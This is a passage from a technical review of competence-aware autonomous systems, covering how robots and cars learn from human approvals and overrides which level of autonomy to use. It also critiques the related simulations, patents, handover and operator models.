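| $l_2$, supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $l_3$, unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

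At first, the robot asked permission for almost half its actions. By episode 25 it was doing half its actions under supervision, and by episode 100 it no longer used either of these middle autonomy levels.

The human carried out 12.5% of the actions in both the first and last episodes, but the number of actions may have fallen. The percentages fit 3 human actions out of 24 in the first episode and 1 out of 8 in the last. If those counts are correct, refused requests, which use up a step each, may explain some of the first episode's extra length. The simple fractions also suggest that the table describes single episodes, although the researchers ran 10 trials and averaged their other results.

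The expected cost of the delivery rose in the first few episodes and then fell steadily. By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was level-optimal in almost all the states its policy could reach. Across all states, level-optimality stayed at about 90%, because a robot that has settled on one route no longer visits the others.

Level-optimality over reachable states can rise even if the robot learns nothing about the states where it was wrong. Suppose its policy can reach 20 states and uses the wrong level in five of them, for a level-optimality of 75%. If the planner then finds a route that reaches only the other 15, level-optimality becomes 100%. This is good enough for the current delivery, but the next one may go through the five states that the robot now avoids.

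The second experiment therefore drew a new start and destination for every episode. Level-optimality across all states reached about 95% by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals. Learning the right levels for the whole campus took only about 100 more signals than learning them for one delivery. This result is the more useful of the two because a robot trained this way could start an unfamiliar delivery with nearly the right levels.

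Basich and colleagues argue that the signals add no work for the human, because each is a by-product of help that the robot needed anyway. This is true of approvals and overrides, but gated exploration also has the robot ask whether it may use a new level, and answering that question doesn't help the robot get through a door.

### Passing an obstruction

The 2020 car experiment used a single-lane road with an obstacle in the car's lane. Before the car enters the oncoming lane, $\kappa$ permits only $l_0$ and $l_1$, so the car must get permission or hand over control. Once in the oncoming lane, $\kappa$ permits only $l_0$ and $l_2$, because stopping there to wait for an answer would be dangerous. The car may also be unable to retreat, because a vehicle behind it can move into the space it left.

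Because mistakes here could be very serious, the researchers limited how far the car could generalise. When it received approval to edge out with an oncoming vehicle far away, it inferred nothing about edging out at other distances. The car still reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, most of them in the first 20 episodes. By then its best plan used only unsupervised autonomy, so it received no more signals from which to learn about the remaining states.

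In the 2023 version of the task, the car became level-optimal in every reachable state after slightly more than 100 signals. Learning was slower than in the navigation task, which Basich and colleagues attribute to the stricter threshold for adding $l_3$. The average cost over 1,000 simulated runs came close to its lowest value before the car was level-optimal in all reachable states, because errors in states it seldom reaches add little to the cost.

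All the signals in this version were overrides. A hundred signals is few for a learning algorithm, but a real driver would have to take the wheel a hundred times as the car attempted to pass an obstruction.

### Four simulated drivers in Amherst

In the navigation experiment, Basich and colleagues chose starting points and destinations at random from their map of the Amherst area. They simulated four drivers, three with a fixed consistency of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 and one whose consistency began at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 after each trip. The car reached 100% level-optimality on the reachable states with all four drivers.

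With the driver at 0.8, the car needed roughly twice as many signals as with the others, perhaps for two reasons. This driver overrides 10% of the manoeuvres they have no objection to, closer to the 0.15 threshold for adding $l_3$ than the 5% that a driver at 0.9 overrides. At the difficult junctions, supervision and handing over also have the same expected cost with this driver, so a small error in the estimate can change which level looks better.

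The car learned about as quickly with the improving driver as with the drivers whose consistency was 0.9 and 1.0. Basich and colleagues take this as evidence that the system can cope with someone who understands it poorly at first. But the improving driver starts at 0.6 and gains 0.1 per trip, so the feedback is perfectly consistent from the fifth trip onwards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with a driver who takes months to understand the car.

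On one fixed route, with the driver at 0.9, the car's costs fell substantially within 40 signals. The map has more than 40 combinations of place, traffic and visibility, so the car must have applied what it learned in one situation to others. It predicted the driver's responses with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts situations using simple questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian and whether something blocks the view.

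The simulated drivers follow rules of this kind. For example, when the car goes straight, turns left or makes a U-turn, the driver overrides if the view is blocked and there is either a pedestrian or more than one other vehicle. If the view is clear, the driver overrides when there is a pedestrian and more than two other vehicles. A decision tree can represent this rule exactly. A real driver who reacts to how fast a cyclist is approaching, or to a near miss earlier in the day, would probably be harder to predict.

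The simulated drivers' mistakes are also unusually convenient because each is independent of the others. By simple counting, five manoeuvres in a row without an override could lead the car to propose $l_3$. A driver at 0.9 who ought to override every time would let five pass with a probability of about one in three million, but a real driver who is on the phone could easily do so.

All of these drivers except the improving one satisfy the convergence theorem's main assumption, that feedback is stationary, and the improving driver violates it for only four trips. It is therefore unsurprising that the car reached 100%. The number of signals is more informative, though these drivers are easy to learn from. The 2020 paper does not explain how its simulated humans chose their responses, so it is harder to judge how favourable those tests were.

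Level-optimality would also be hard to measure with real drivers. The researchers could calculate it because they had written the rules that determine the right autonomy level. Nobody has such rules for a real person, so a road test would need another measure, such as the number of interventions per trip or the driver's workload.

### A baseline that never learns

The 2020 experiments compare each system only with its own earlier performance. In 2023, Basich and colleagues added a baseline car for the navigation task. It plans with the domain model alone, while a person supervises every action and overrides the car when necessary. The competence-aware car had a much lower average cost than the baseline over 100 simulated trips on the fixed route.

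Part of this advantage has nothing to do with learning. From the first day, the competence-aware car may drive unsupervised on clear roads, whereas the baseline pays for supervision everywhere. The two invented routes from the section on costs show how much this could matter. Route A (12 units of road, four intersections) needs the driver twice, and Route B (17 units, five intersections) never does. With a perfectly consistent driver and the simulation's prices, the true costs are:

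| Car and route | Roads | Intersections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always supervised, Route A | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| Competence-aware before learning, Route A | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Competence-aware after learning, Route B | 17 | 50 | 67 |

The trained car's cost is 21 units lower than the baseline's, but 12 of those units come from the initial permission to drive alone on clear roads and only nine from learning. A fairer baseline would be a car with the same starting profile that never updates its estimates. Another useful comparison would be a simple fixed rule, such as handing over control at any junction with a pedestrian and a blocked view.

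The size of the advantage also depends on the human costs, which the researchers assigned without measuring anyone's effort. If watching the car had a cost of zero, the baseline and the untrained car would both have a total cost of 72 in this example, and the trained car's would be only five units lower. If watching had the same cost as driving, the baseline would do far worse.

Basich and colleagues also counted feedback signals over 100 trips. The count rose linearly for the baseline and levelled off for the competence-aware car, which they interpret as a large difference in the burden on the human. The baseline's count rose linearly because a car that never changes its behaviour provokes overrides at the same average rate on every trip.

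A signal count is also a poor measure of burden, because a driver who makes a turn by hand at $l_0$ sends no signal. At a difficult junction, the always-supervised car tries to turn, and the driver overrides it and makes the turn, which adds one signal. The trained car hands over, and the driver makes the same turn without adding a signal. The human cost in the simulation rises from 1 to 10 with this change, because the simulation counts the override penalty as a system cost. Fewer signals mean less work for the driver only where the car has begun to drive alone or has found a route with fewer difficult junctions.

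The car did change its routes in this way, but Basich and colleagues only show the changes on maps and don't report how much human effort the new routes saved. That figure would have been a better test of the system's purpose than the number of signals.

### Drivers with reasons the planner ignores

In these tests, the car's state included everything that the driver's rules depended on. Basich and colleagues then simulated drivers who also cared about things the planner ignored, to test iterative state space refinement. In the navigation task, the car could detect six such features:

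- a vehicle behind it;
- a vehicle to its left;
- a vehicle to its right;
- whether it had been waiting;
- day or night;
- sun, rain or snow.

The method looks for states where the car has plenty of data but still cannot predict the driver's response with confidence. It picks one, finds the unused features that seem most closely related to the responses there, and retrains the predictor with each candidate. It adds the best candidate if the predictor's Matthews correlation coefficient on separate data rises by at least 0.2. This coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing.

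A "cautious" driver refused to let the car drive itself at all on snowy nights and took over at intersections on rainy nights. A "conscientious" driver took over when the car was holding up a vehicle behind it. The obstacle-passing task also had a "rushed" driver, who took over when the car waited too long. Neither the weather nor the traffic behind affected what the simulated car could do, so it was learning its drivers' preferences rather than its own technical limits.

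With refinement, the navigating car became level-optimal in all the states it visited and needed far fewer signals. It added only features that the driver used. In the obstacle-passing task, the system became level-optimal in all or nearly all visited states with each of the three drivers after fewer than 50 signals.

Without refinement, the car in the obstacle-passing task learned to hand over control in much of the state space. On some trips this happened to suit the weather or traffic, so the car scored highly and received no signals. On other trips it was the wrong choice, but a driver already in control cannot signal that the car could have managed alone.

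The method's search was fairly easy because every reason the simulated drivers had was on a list of four or six features. The method could not have found a reason missing from the list.

### Overrides by two safety drivers

Basich and colleagues saw signs in data from a real prototype vehicle that designers would struggle to make such a list complete. In 2020 they had listed experiments with people on the prototype as future work. The 2023 paper tests the learning method only in simulation, but includes a preliminary analysis of overrides by two safety drivers. The prototype could either drive under supervision or hand over control, and the driver overrode it by braking or accelerating while it was driving.

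For each driver, the researchers calculated the correlation between three kinds of override and the 11 features in the car's model. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They report that no feature had a correlation stronger than ±0.4, and conclude that even experts struggle to include everything that matters to a driver in the model.

Their table contradicts the first part of this claim for the second driver, for whom one feature has a correlation of −0.410 with the third kind of override and another has a correlation of −0.549. The claim holds for the first driver, whose strongest correlation is −0.399. Single features still predict the overrides poorly, since only two of the 66 values are exceptions and even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation.

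A driver may respond to a combination of features, so weak correlations between individual features and the overrides do not show that features are missing. The simulated driver's rule for right turns, for example, requires a blocked view, a pedestrian and another vehicle all at once. If each of these occurs half the time, independently of the others, each has a correlation of only about 0.38 with the overrides. All three would count as weak by the ±0.4 standard, although together they predict every response. To find out whether the prototype's model lacked features, the researchers would have to test how well all 11 features together predict the overrides.

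They also conclude that drivers differ too much for one feedback model to fit everyone. The table partly supports this. One feature's correlation with the second kind of override is −0.146 for the first driver and 0.255 for the second driver. But another feature has almost the same correlations for both drivers (−0.379, 0.257 and 0.205 for the first, and −0.372, 0.311 and 0.208 for the second).

The paper does not report the number of overrides, so the differences are hard to interpret. If there were 50 observations per driver, chance alone would typically move each correlation by about 0.14, and a gap of 0.4 between two drivers would be suggestive but not conclusive. Two safety drivers are also a small sample, and people whose job is to watch a prototype may intervene at different moments from ordinary car owners.

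### The Nissan patents

The partnership with Nissan also led to two patents. The US patent office granted Basich and colleagues the first, number 11,307,585, on 19 April 2022. Nissan North America, the University of Massachusetts and Renault own it jointly. The claims in the published application cover a car that uses an autonomy model and a feedback model to choose an action and a level of autonomy, and a planner that makes these choices by solving an extended SSP.

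In that application, Basich and colleagues describe how the model would fit into a car's control system. The system starts a separate planning module for each situation it detects, such as a pedestrian, an intersection or a lane change, and then picks one of the actions the modules propose. A module might otherwise only act alone or call for help, but the invention lets it choose among several levels of autonomy and rely less on people as it learns from them. According to the application, this matters commercially because a remote operator may take a long time to respond while the car blocks traffic, and because a company whose cars ask for help more often needs more operators.

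The second patent covers state space refinement. Patent Leaderboard's *Connor Basich* page lists it as number 12,344,280, dated 1 July 2025. According to the trade publication Just Auto, the application describes a system that identifies the features it needs to distinguish between the human's responses and retrains its feedback model. An examiner grants a patent only after accepting that the invention is new and not obvious, but the applicant does not have to show that it reduces anyone's workload.

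## What the state and level structure assumes about the domain

In the simulations, three or four fixed levels covered every situation, control transferred instantly, and the car always knew its exact state. Each of these assumptions can fail in real tasks. A designer can fix some of these failures by adding information to the state. The assumption about when people override is harder to fix, and if it is false, the planner can choose the wrong level no matter how much feedback it receives.

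### A few fixed levels, one for each action

A competence-aware system picks an autonomy level before each action and keeps it until the action ends. Other recent designs differ in when the level changes and who changes it.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) treat a level of automation as a design decision. Each level is a version of the system with its own set of actions that the automation controls. For each version, they search for a strategy that keeps the car safe under every driver behavior their model allows. If they find none, they give the automation more actions and search again.

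Their example car also switches between three modes while driving. It accepts the driver's acceleration, gives the driver a hint, or brakes, depending on the gap to the car in front and the time to a collision, which the controller predicts one or two steps ahead. A competence-aware car can't react this way if its action is a whole left turn. If a cyclist appears halfway through a turn at $l_3$, the planner can't switch to $l_2$ until the turn is over. Shorter actions would help, but the plan would have more steps.

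*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of level to the operator of a team of exploration robots. At the mission level the robots choose their own objectives, at the task level the operator tells a robot what to do, and at the driver level the operator steers it. The operator can change the level of one robot or the whole team at any time. In a field test that imitated prospecting on the Moon, one operator and five robots completed 82.3% of their tasks, even though one robot failed completely.

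An operator who sends a robot to a particular rock gives it more information than an approval or an override would. Basich and colleagues leave direct commands of this kind to future work. But with a competence-aware planner, the operator would not have to decide which robot needs attention.

Levels might also form a continuous range. In Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, a two-armed robot blends the operator's command $u_h$ with its own command $u_r$:

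$$u = \alpha u_h + (1-\alpha) u_r.$$

If the operator moves the drill 10 mm to the left, the robot's controller commands 2 mm, and the operator's weight is $\alpha = 0.25$, the drill moves 4 mm. Although $\alpha$ can take any value from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues set the weights in advance and keep them constant within each stage of a task, and the operator picks one of three modes for each skill. Their "continuous" spectrum is therefore also a short list of settings in practice. They found that the robot did best alone in well-calibrated conditions, while shared control coped better with disturbances too large for the automatic routine to correct. A planner that chose the mode to suit the situation could benefit from both.

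The standard transition equations cannot describe blended robot and human commands, because they assume that either the robot or the human determines the outcome at each moment. If a robot steers left around a post and its operator steers right, either command alone would avoid the post, but their average leads straight into it. No mixture of the two outcomes includes that collision. A designer would have to give each blended level its own transition function, which the general definition by Basich and colleagues in 2020 allows.

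Finer levels also make the problem larger. Eleven levels, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would raise the number of state-action pairs in the overtaking simulation from 1,350 to $150 \times 11^2 = 18{,}150$. The system would also have less feedback for each level, unless it could generalise from one value of $\alpha$ to the next.

### Levels that the cost order cannot rank

The order of the levels matters because gated exploration proposes only adjacent levels. In the journal version, Basich and colleagues rank two levels only if one costs no more than the other on every task. The printed inequality seems to be reversed, but correcting it would not change which levels are adjacent.

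Levels that the order cannot rank are a more serious problem. Take a car that meets only easy junctions, where the driver always approves and never overrides, and hard ones, where the driver always refuses or overrides. With the prices of the navigation simulation, and a level that stays fixed for the whole task, the costs per junction are:

| Level | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
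| $l_0$, no autonomy | 20 | 20 |
| $l_1$, verified | 12 | Infinite |
| $l_2$, supervised | 11 | 21 |
| $l_3$, unsupervised | 10 | 10 |

The cost of $l_1$ at a hard junction is infinite because the driver never approves and the car may not switch to another level. Handing over ($l_0$) costs more than supervision ($l_2$) at easy junctions and less at hard ones, so the order does not rank $l_0$ against $l_2$. It does not rank $l_0$ against $l_1$ either. The only level adjacent to $l_0$ is $l_3$, which costs less than $l_0$ at both kinds of junction. A car that starts with only $l_0$ could therefore ask only for permission to drive unsupervised ($l_3$), without first trying $l_1$ or $l_2$.

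If driving alone through a hard junction also carried an expected accident loss of 50, the cost at $l_3$ there would be 60. The order could then no longer rank $l_0$ against any other level. A car that started at $l_0$ would have no other level to propose, so it would always hand over control, even at junctions where its driver would let it drive.

The order also depends on the driver's true responses, which nobody knows at deployment. The four levels form a simple chain from lowest to highest cost if the driver never objects, but they might not with a different driver.

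A designer can avoid all this by specifying directly which levels are adjacent. Basich and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that the theory extends to any graph that connects two levels when the system could change from one to the other. The journal paper lists its four standard levels as a chain from $l_0$ to $l_3$. Such a chain expresses gradual gains in autonomy better than the comparison of costs does.

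### One step of memory

The state stores only the last level, so it cannot represent a driver's growing fatigue or frustration. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this and call the stored level a coarse approximation.

Its accuracy depends on how quickly the burden grows. Suppose the first manoeuvre by hand adds 10 to the driver's burden and each further one in a row adds 2 more than the one before. Ten in a row then add 190. With one stored level, a designer can set one figure for the first manoeuvre and another for all later ones. If the later figure is 12, which is right for the second manoeuvre, the planner calculates a total of 118 for all ten and undervalues a detour that would give the driver a rest. A later figure of 20 gives the right total for ten manoeuvres but gives 30 instead of 22 for two.

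The designer could instead store how many consecutive manoeuvres the driver has made by hand, up to ten. In the navigation simulation, this would raise the number of states for each intersection and heading from 80 to 260. Also storing the refused action (see the section on planning) would increase that number further.

The stored level also doesn't record whether the driver just overrode the car. After an override at $l_2$, the next state stores $l_2$, just as it would if the driver had only watched. The planner therefore predicts the same response whether the driver is holding the wheel or has their hands free. It can also choose $l_3$ for the next action even if the driver hasn't given back control.

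### Handovers that take time or fail

Both versions of the model treat a change of control as immediate. Wray and colleagues had already modelled the handover itself in 2016. In their model, the state records who is in control, and each action includes a choice of who should be in control next. If $x$ is the current controller, $y$ the requested one and $x'$ the one who ends up in control, the transition probability is

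$$T_+ = \begin{cases} T_x(s,a,s'), & \text{if } x = y = x', \\ T_x(s,a,s')\;\eta(x' \mid s,x,y), & \text{if } x \neq y, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The current controller carries out the present step even while requesting a change. The function $\eta$ gives the probability that the change succeeds. (Wray and colleagues write it as $\rho$, which denotes human cost in competence-aware systems.) Nobody loses control without a request, so this model has no sudden overrides.

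To find $\eta$, they model the handover as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner has only imperfect evidence about the state. The state includes the time left, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition, which the car estimates from noisy sensors. The car can send increasingly persistent messages or abort. The route planner then solves an SSP that uses the success rates from this smaller problem. In the full version of the paper, Wray and colleagues tested the method on road data from ten cities.

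If handovers can fail, that changes when a car should ask the driver to take over. Suppose a car can drive itself only as far as the edge of a mapped area, and each request to the driver succeeds with probability 0.8. The car makes one request per step until the driver takes over. Each step the driver then drives before the edge has a human cost of 10, as in the navigation simulation.

| Steps before the edge at which the car first asks | Chance that every request fails | Expected extra steps by hand |
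|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.76 |

If the penalty for a failed handover is below 50, the car should wait until the last step to start one. It should start two steps before the edge if the penalty is between 50 and 300, and at least three steps before if it is above 300. A planner that assumes handovers succeed instantly doesn't start early, so its handovers fail one time in five.

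The best choice of level can depend on how reliable the handover is, although Basich and colleagues regard the two as separate problems. At a hard junction, handing over costs 20 and supervision costs 21. If one handover in five fails and each failure adds a cost of 50, the expected cost of handing over rises to 30. Supervision may then be the better choice, because a driver who is already watching can probably take the wheel more reliably.

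A designer could combine the two models by storing the current controller as well as the last level. This would distinguish a driver who has just overridden the car from one who has only watched. The car would still need somewhere safe to go when a handover fails. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abort safely by pulling over, which may not be possible on a narrow bridge or in a tunnel.

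### A state the car can see

An SSP model assumes that the current state is always known. A real car's sensors may not show whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. A POMDP planner uses a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state the car might be in. Basich and colleagues name two obstacles to using belief states in a competence-aware system: assigning feedback to the right state, and defining competence.

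Suppose the car believes that there is a pedestrian behind the van with probability 0.3, and the driver, who has a better view, overrides. If the car knew that this driver overrides 90% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 5% of the time when there is not, it could work out the probability of a pedestrian from the override:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89.$$

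The car could then assign most of the override to the state with a pedestrian. But the car still has to learn the driver's override rates. At first it assumes a rate of 50% in both states, so the override gives no evidence about whether a pedestrian is present, and the car assigns 70% of the override to the clear road. A learning method could estimate the override rates and the hidden states together, but it might settle on a wrong combination that fits the data as well as the right one.

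Competence is difficult to define because the best level for a belief state may not be the best level in any of the states that the car might be in. Suppose the driver always overrides when there is a pedestrian and never otherwise, and that driving alone past a pedestrian carries an expected loss of 40. With the same prices as before, the costs are:

| Level | Clear road | Pedestrian | Average for this belief |
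|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$, no autonomy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $l_2$, supervised | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| $l_3$, unsupervised | 10 | 50 | 22 |

The car's competence is $l_3$ on the clear road and $l_0$ with a pedestrian, but supervision has the lowest average cost because the driver can see behind the van and decide whether to step in. In the navigation simulation, supervision lost its value once the car had learned the driver's habits, partly because the car could see everything that mattered to the driver. With a hidden pedestrian, supervision could remain useful however long the car learns.

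Basich and colleagues suggest defining competence as a function of what the system observes instead of its state. This would give a car one level for the observation "a van blocks the view". But the car should probably be more careful if it has just seen someone walk behind the van than if the street has been empty for a minute, even though its current observation is the same. Defining competence as a function of the belief state would capture this difference, but there are infinitely many belief states, so level-optimality could no longer be a share of a finite number of states.

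The driver's attention and mood are hidden too. Hajnorouzi and colleagues used a simulated driver to learn a model with 13 internal states, in which the driver's response depends on the current internal state and the gap to the car in front. A planner could use such a model to represent the driver as having a longer memory, but it would need to know the driver's current internal state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a controller can observe a person's full mental state, and they suggest estimating it from signs such as gaze direction.

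### Features that the human uses and the planner ignores

Even a state that the car observes perfectly may lack a feature that matters to the human. State space refinement, described in the section on experiments, looks for such features when the human's responses are hard to predict. Basich and colleagues prove that it eventually leaves no states where those responses are poorly predicted if the system can sense every feature the human uses, the human is consistent enough, and feedback keeps arriving for every state and action.

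The system may still have missed some features despite this guarantee, because the method examines a state only if, for some action, no signal has a predicted probability above a threshold. If the human gives the right signal at least 90% of the time, that threshold must be below 0.9.

Suppose a driver takes over only when the road is icy, which happens on 3% of trips, and the car has a thermometer that its planner does not use. The car can achieve 97% accuracy by always predicting "no override", so the method never uses the thermometer readings. An override rate of 3% is also low enough to meet the thresholds for adding $l_3$ in both simulations. The method can therefore easily miss rare reasons for overrides, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

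Basich and colleagues also remark that adding a feature never turns a well-predicted state into a poorly predicted one. This is true mainly because of how they count states. For example, a driver might never override the car at a junction in dry weather, which occurs 90% of the time, but override it half the time in rain. Without the weather in its state, the car predicts the driver's response correctly 95% of the time. Adding the weather splits the junction into a dry state, where the car always predicts correctly, and a wet state, where it is right only half the time. Basich and colleagues would say that the original state no longer exists, so it has not become poorly predicted. The split is still an improvement, because it reveals that the car should look for another feature in wet weather.

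A robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them is a harder case than the drivers in the experiments, because the type of door determines whether the robot succeeds. Refinement relies on the human to stop any action that would fail, and Basich and colleagues also assume that the domain model is accurate wherever the human lets the robot act alone.

Under these assumptions, the domain model can give every door a success probability of 1, because the human lets the robot open only push doors. The model's predictions under supervision are then correct, since the human takes over at pull doors. But at $l_3$ the planner would still use a success probability of 1 for every door, although the robot would fail at half of them. Only the human's refusal to permit $l_3$ would prevent this mistake.

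A success probability of 0.5 would be right for $l_3$ but wrong for supervision. If the human overrides half the attempts and always opens the door after overriding, the standard equation gives an overall success probability of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, but every door actually opens. No single success probability is right for both levels until the robot can tell the doors apart.

### Overrides that prevent failures

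The doors illustrate a more general problem. The standard equation for supervision multiplies the probability of no override by the ordinary transition function $T$. It therefore assumes that, within a given state, a supervisor is equally likely to override an attempt whether it would have failed or succeeded, although a good supervisor is more likely to override one that would have failed.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. An unsupervised manoeuvre fails with probability 0.05, and each failure costs $F$. A supervising driver overrides with probability 0.05 and then always completes the manoeuvre safely. Supervision costs 1 and an override costs 10, as in the navigation simulation. Unsupervised driving then has an expected cost of $0.05F$, excluding the task cost, which is the same at both levels.

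If the driver overrides exactly the attempts that would have failed, supervision costs

$$1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.5.$$

It is better than driving alone if $0.05F > 1.5$, so if a failure costs more than 30.

Under the standard equation, the 95% of attempts that the driver does not override still fail at the usual rate. The probability of a failure is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, and supervision appears to cost

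$$1.5 + 0.0475F.$$

The planner's estimated cost of supervision is below $0.05F$, its estimate for driving alone, only if the failure cost $F$ exceeds 600. When $F = 200$, the planner estimates 11 for supervision and 10 for driving alone, so it chooses to drive alone even though the true cost of supervision is 1.5.

Most drivers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. If the driver catches a share $c$ of the failures, and the override probability stays at 0.05, supervision is worthwhile when $F > 30/c$:

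| Share of failures the driver catches | Failure cost above which supervision is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 5% (overrides unrelated to failures) | 600 |
| 0% | Never |

More feedback would not correct the planner's mistake. The system uses feedback to learn how often people override, and in this example its estimate of that probability is already exact. Basich and colleagues assume that the system starts with a complete model of the task and does not need to learn a better one. A level-optimal car would still drive alone, because the definition of competence uses the same transition function.

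As with approvals, adding the driver's reasons to the state can help. But a driver may also react to something that happens during the manoeuvre, such as the car drifting towards the kerb. The planner cannot include that in the state before choosing the action.

A more direct repair uses the general definition in the 2020 paper, where Basich and colleagues build the transition function of a competence-aware system from a separate function $T_l$ for each level. A designer could therefore give supervised autonomy its own outcomes, with a failure probability of 0 in this example instead of 0.0475. Overrides and failures are independent in their standard four-level example, but the framework does not require this.

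The designer would still need to find the right numbers. A system can estimate the failure rate under supervision by counting failures, but it cannot count the failures that overrides prevented, because once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. A record with 5% overrides and no failures could come from a driver who prevents an accident with every override, or from a nervous driver whose car never fails. Unsupervised driving would add an expected loss of $0.05F$ per manoeuvre in the first case and save the whole cost of supervision in the second. To tell these cases apart, engineers would have to replay the overridden manoeuvres in a simulator or let the car finish some of them where a failure would do no harm.

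## Operators who differ, tire or become unavailable

A competence-aware system can learn that its driver overrides one turn in ten, but it assumes this rate never changes. If an alert driver and a tired one share the car, the system learns an average rate that fits neither.

In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), Costen, Rigter and colleagues object that Basich and colleagues assume a perfect human who can always take over safely. The objection is overstated, because the human transition function $\tau$ can give a driver any chance of failure, and the feedback profile $\lambda$ can include mistaken overrides. But neither $\tau$ nor $\lambda$ changes with the person's condition, and the planner can call on only one person.

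### Choosing who is in control

In the stochastic-operator model of Costen and colleagues, several operators, some human and some automatic, can control the same machine, and the planner chooses one at each step. Each operator has a set of *performance profiles*, such as alert and tired. Each profile gives fixed probabilities for what happens while that operator is in control.

The planner can observe the state of the world but not the operator's current profile. It therefore keeps a belief about the profile and updates it from the results of the operator's work, so nobody has to design a sensor for tiredness. Profiles can change at different rates for working and idle operators, so the model can represent recovery during rest.

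In one of their examples, a drone must take a good photo at each of four places. An alert person succeeds with probability 0.9, a tired person with probability 0.3 and the automatic controller with probability 0.6. After each photo, an alert person becomes tired with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of photos after which the person is as likely to be tired as alert. In this example a tired person never recovers.

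If $n = 4$, the chance of tiring is about 0.16 per photo. A person who starts alert is therefore still alert for the second photo with probability 0.84. If that photo is bad, the probability that the person was alert when taking it falls to

$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.1}{0.84 \times 0.1 + 0.16 \times 0.7} \approx 0.43,$$

and to 0.36 for the third photo, since the second may have tired them. The person would then take a good third photo with probability 0.52, so the automatic controller has a better chance. If the second photo had been good, the person's chance would have been 0.77.

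In simulations, this planner used less petrol than one that assumed people tire after a fixed number of photos. Its advantage was largest when the simulated people tired sooner than either planner predicted. Costen and colleagues also tested it on the computer game *Angry Birds*, with a strong or a weak program in place of the human player.

The model has no equivalent of verified or supervised autonomy, because an operator is either in full control or not involved. Each operator follows a policy that the designer computes in advance, so the automatic controller cannot change its route in anticipation of later help. In the drone example, petrol is the only cost, so the person's effort is not counted.

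### Adding the operators to the state

Mahmud and colleagues combine the two approaches in a *contextual competence-aware system* (contextual CAS). The planner still chooses an action and a level of autonomy, but its state now includes the people who might help:

$$\bar S = S_H \times S \times \mathcal{L}.$$

The operator state $S_H$ records the condition of each operator, such as busy or tired. It also holds shared context, such as the weather, the demand from other vehicles and which operator is active. The feedback profile, the human transition function and the human cost $\rho$ can all depend on this state.

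An operator transition function, $T_H$, gives the probability of each next operator state based on the current operator state, the domain state, the action, and the previous and chosen levels. For example, operators might become more attentive when a robot enters a hazardous area. Mahmud and colleagues get the full transition probability by multiplying the 2020 equation for each level by $T_H(s_H')$, the probability that the next operator state is $s_H'$ given those inputs. The operator's next state therefore does not depend on what happened during the action. In this model, a supervisor who had to grab the controls is no more likely to become tired than one who only watched. A designer could correct this by making $T_H$ depend on the feedback signal as well.

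Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that can reach one destination over normal ground, for a reward of 10, or another across ice, for a reward of 100. An expert can cross the ice safely, but the robot or an apprentice would probably slide into the water. Each trip is equally likely to start with an expert or an apprentice on duty.

The contextual CAS goes to the nearer reward of 10 when the apprentice is on duty and crosses the ice when the expert is. Its average reward is 55, before human cost. The stochastic-operator model can also reach both destinations, but the robot follows a fixed policy and always heads for the reward of 10. The expert must therefore take over before the two routes separate, and does more of the driving than necessary.

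The original CAS cannot distinguish the expert from the apprentice, so it estimates that a human crosses the ice safely about half the time. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that it always takes the reward of 10. This is true only if the penalty for falling into the water exceeds 80. With no penalty, crossing the ice has an expected reward of 50, so the original CAS would cross. The contextual CAS would still do better, with an expected reward of 55.

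### What the planner gains by knowing the operator

For their main comparison, Mahmud and colleagues extended the drone task. A person now has to verify the photos, and may be available, partly available or busy because other drones also need help. A partly available operator can still verify photos, but asking that operator to take one has a higher cost. The results were:

| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total |
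|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator only | 262.52 | 240.81 | 21.70 |
| Random choice of operator | 210.95 | 162.2 | 48.82 |
| Stochastic-operator model | 285.81 | 178.4 | 107.40 |
| Stochastic-operator model with human cost | 227.80 | 52.35 | 174.90 |
| Original CAS | 260.01 | 143.7 | 116.00 |
| Contextual CAS | 212.58 | 24.35 | 188.23 |

The contextual CAS has the highest total, although its task reward is barely higher than that of choosing operators at random. It has about 47 fewer units of task reward than the original CAS but 119 fewer units of human cost, which is a net gain if a unit of human cost is worth more than 0.40 units of reward. The break-even value against the stochastic-operator model with human cost is 0.54. The table cannot show which planner would have the higher total at a lower value, because the contextual CAS would then choose a different plan.

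Most of the contextual CAS's advantage over the basic stochastic-operator model comes from accounting for human effort. Adding human cost to the basic model raises the total by 67.5. Moving from there to the contextual CAS, which adds levels of autonomy and chooses the action and operator jointly, raises it by another 13.3.

In this comparison, Mahmud and colleagues let the stochastic-operator model observe the operator's condition directly, which helps the model but also removes the problem that Costen and colleagues designed it to solve. All the planners also had access to the system's true competence, so the table compares their plans after learning, not how well they learn.

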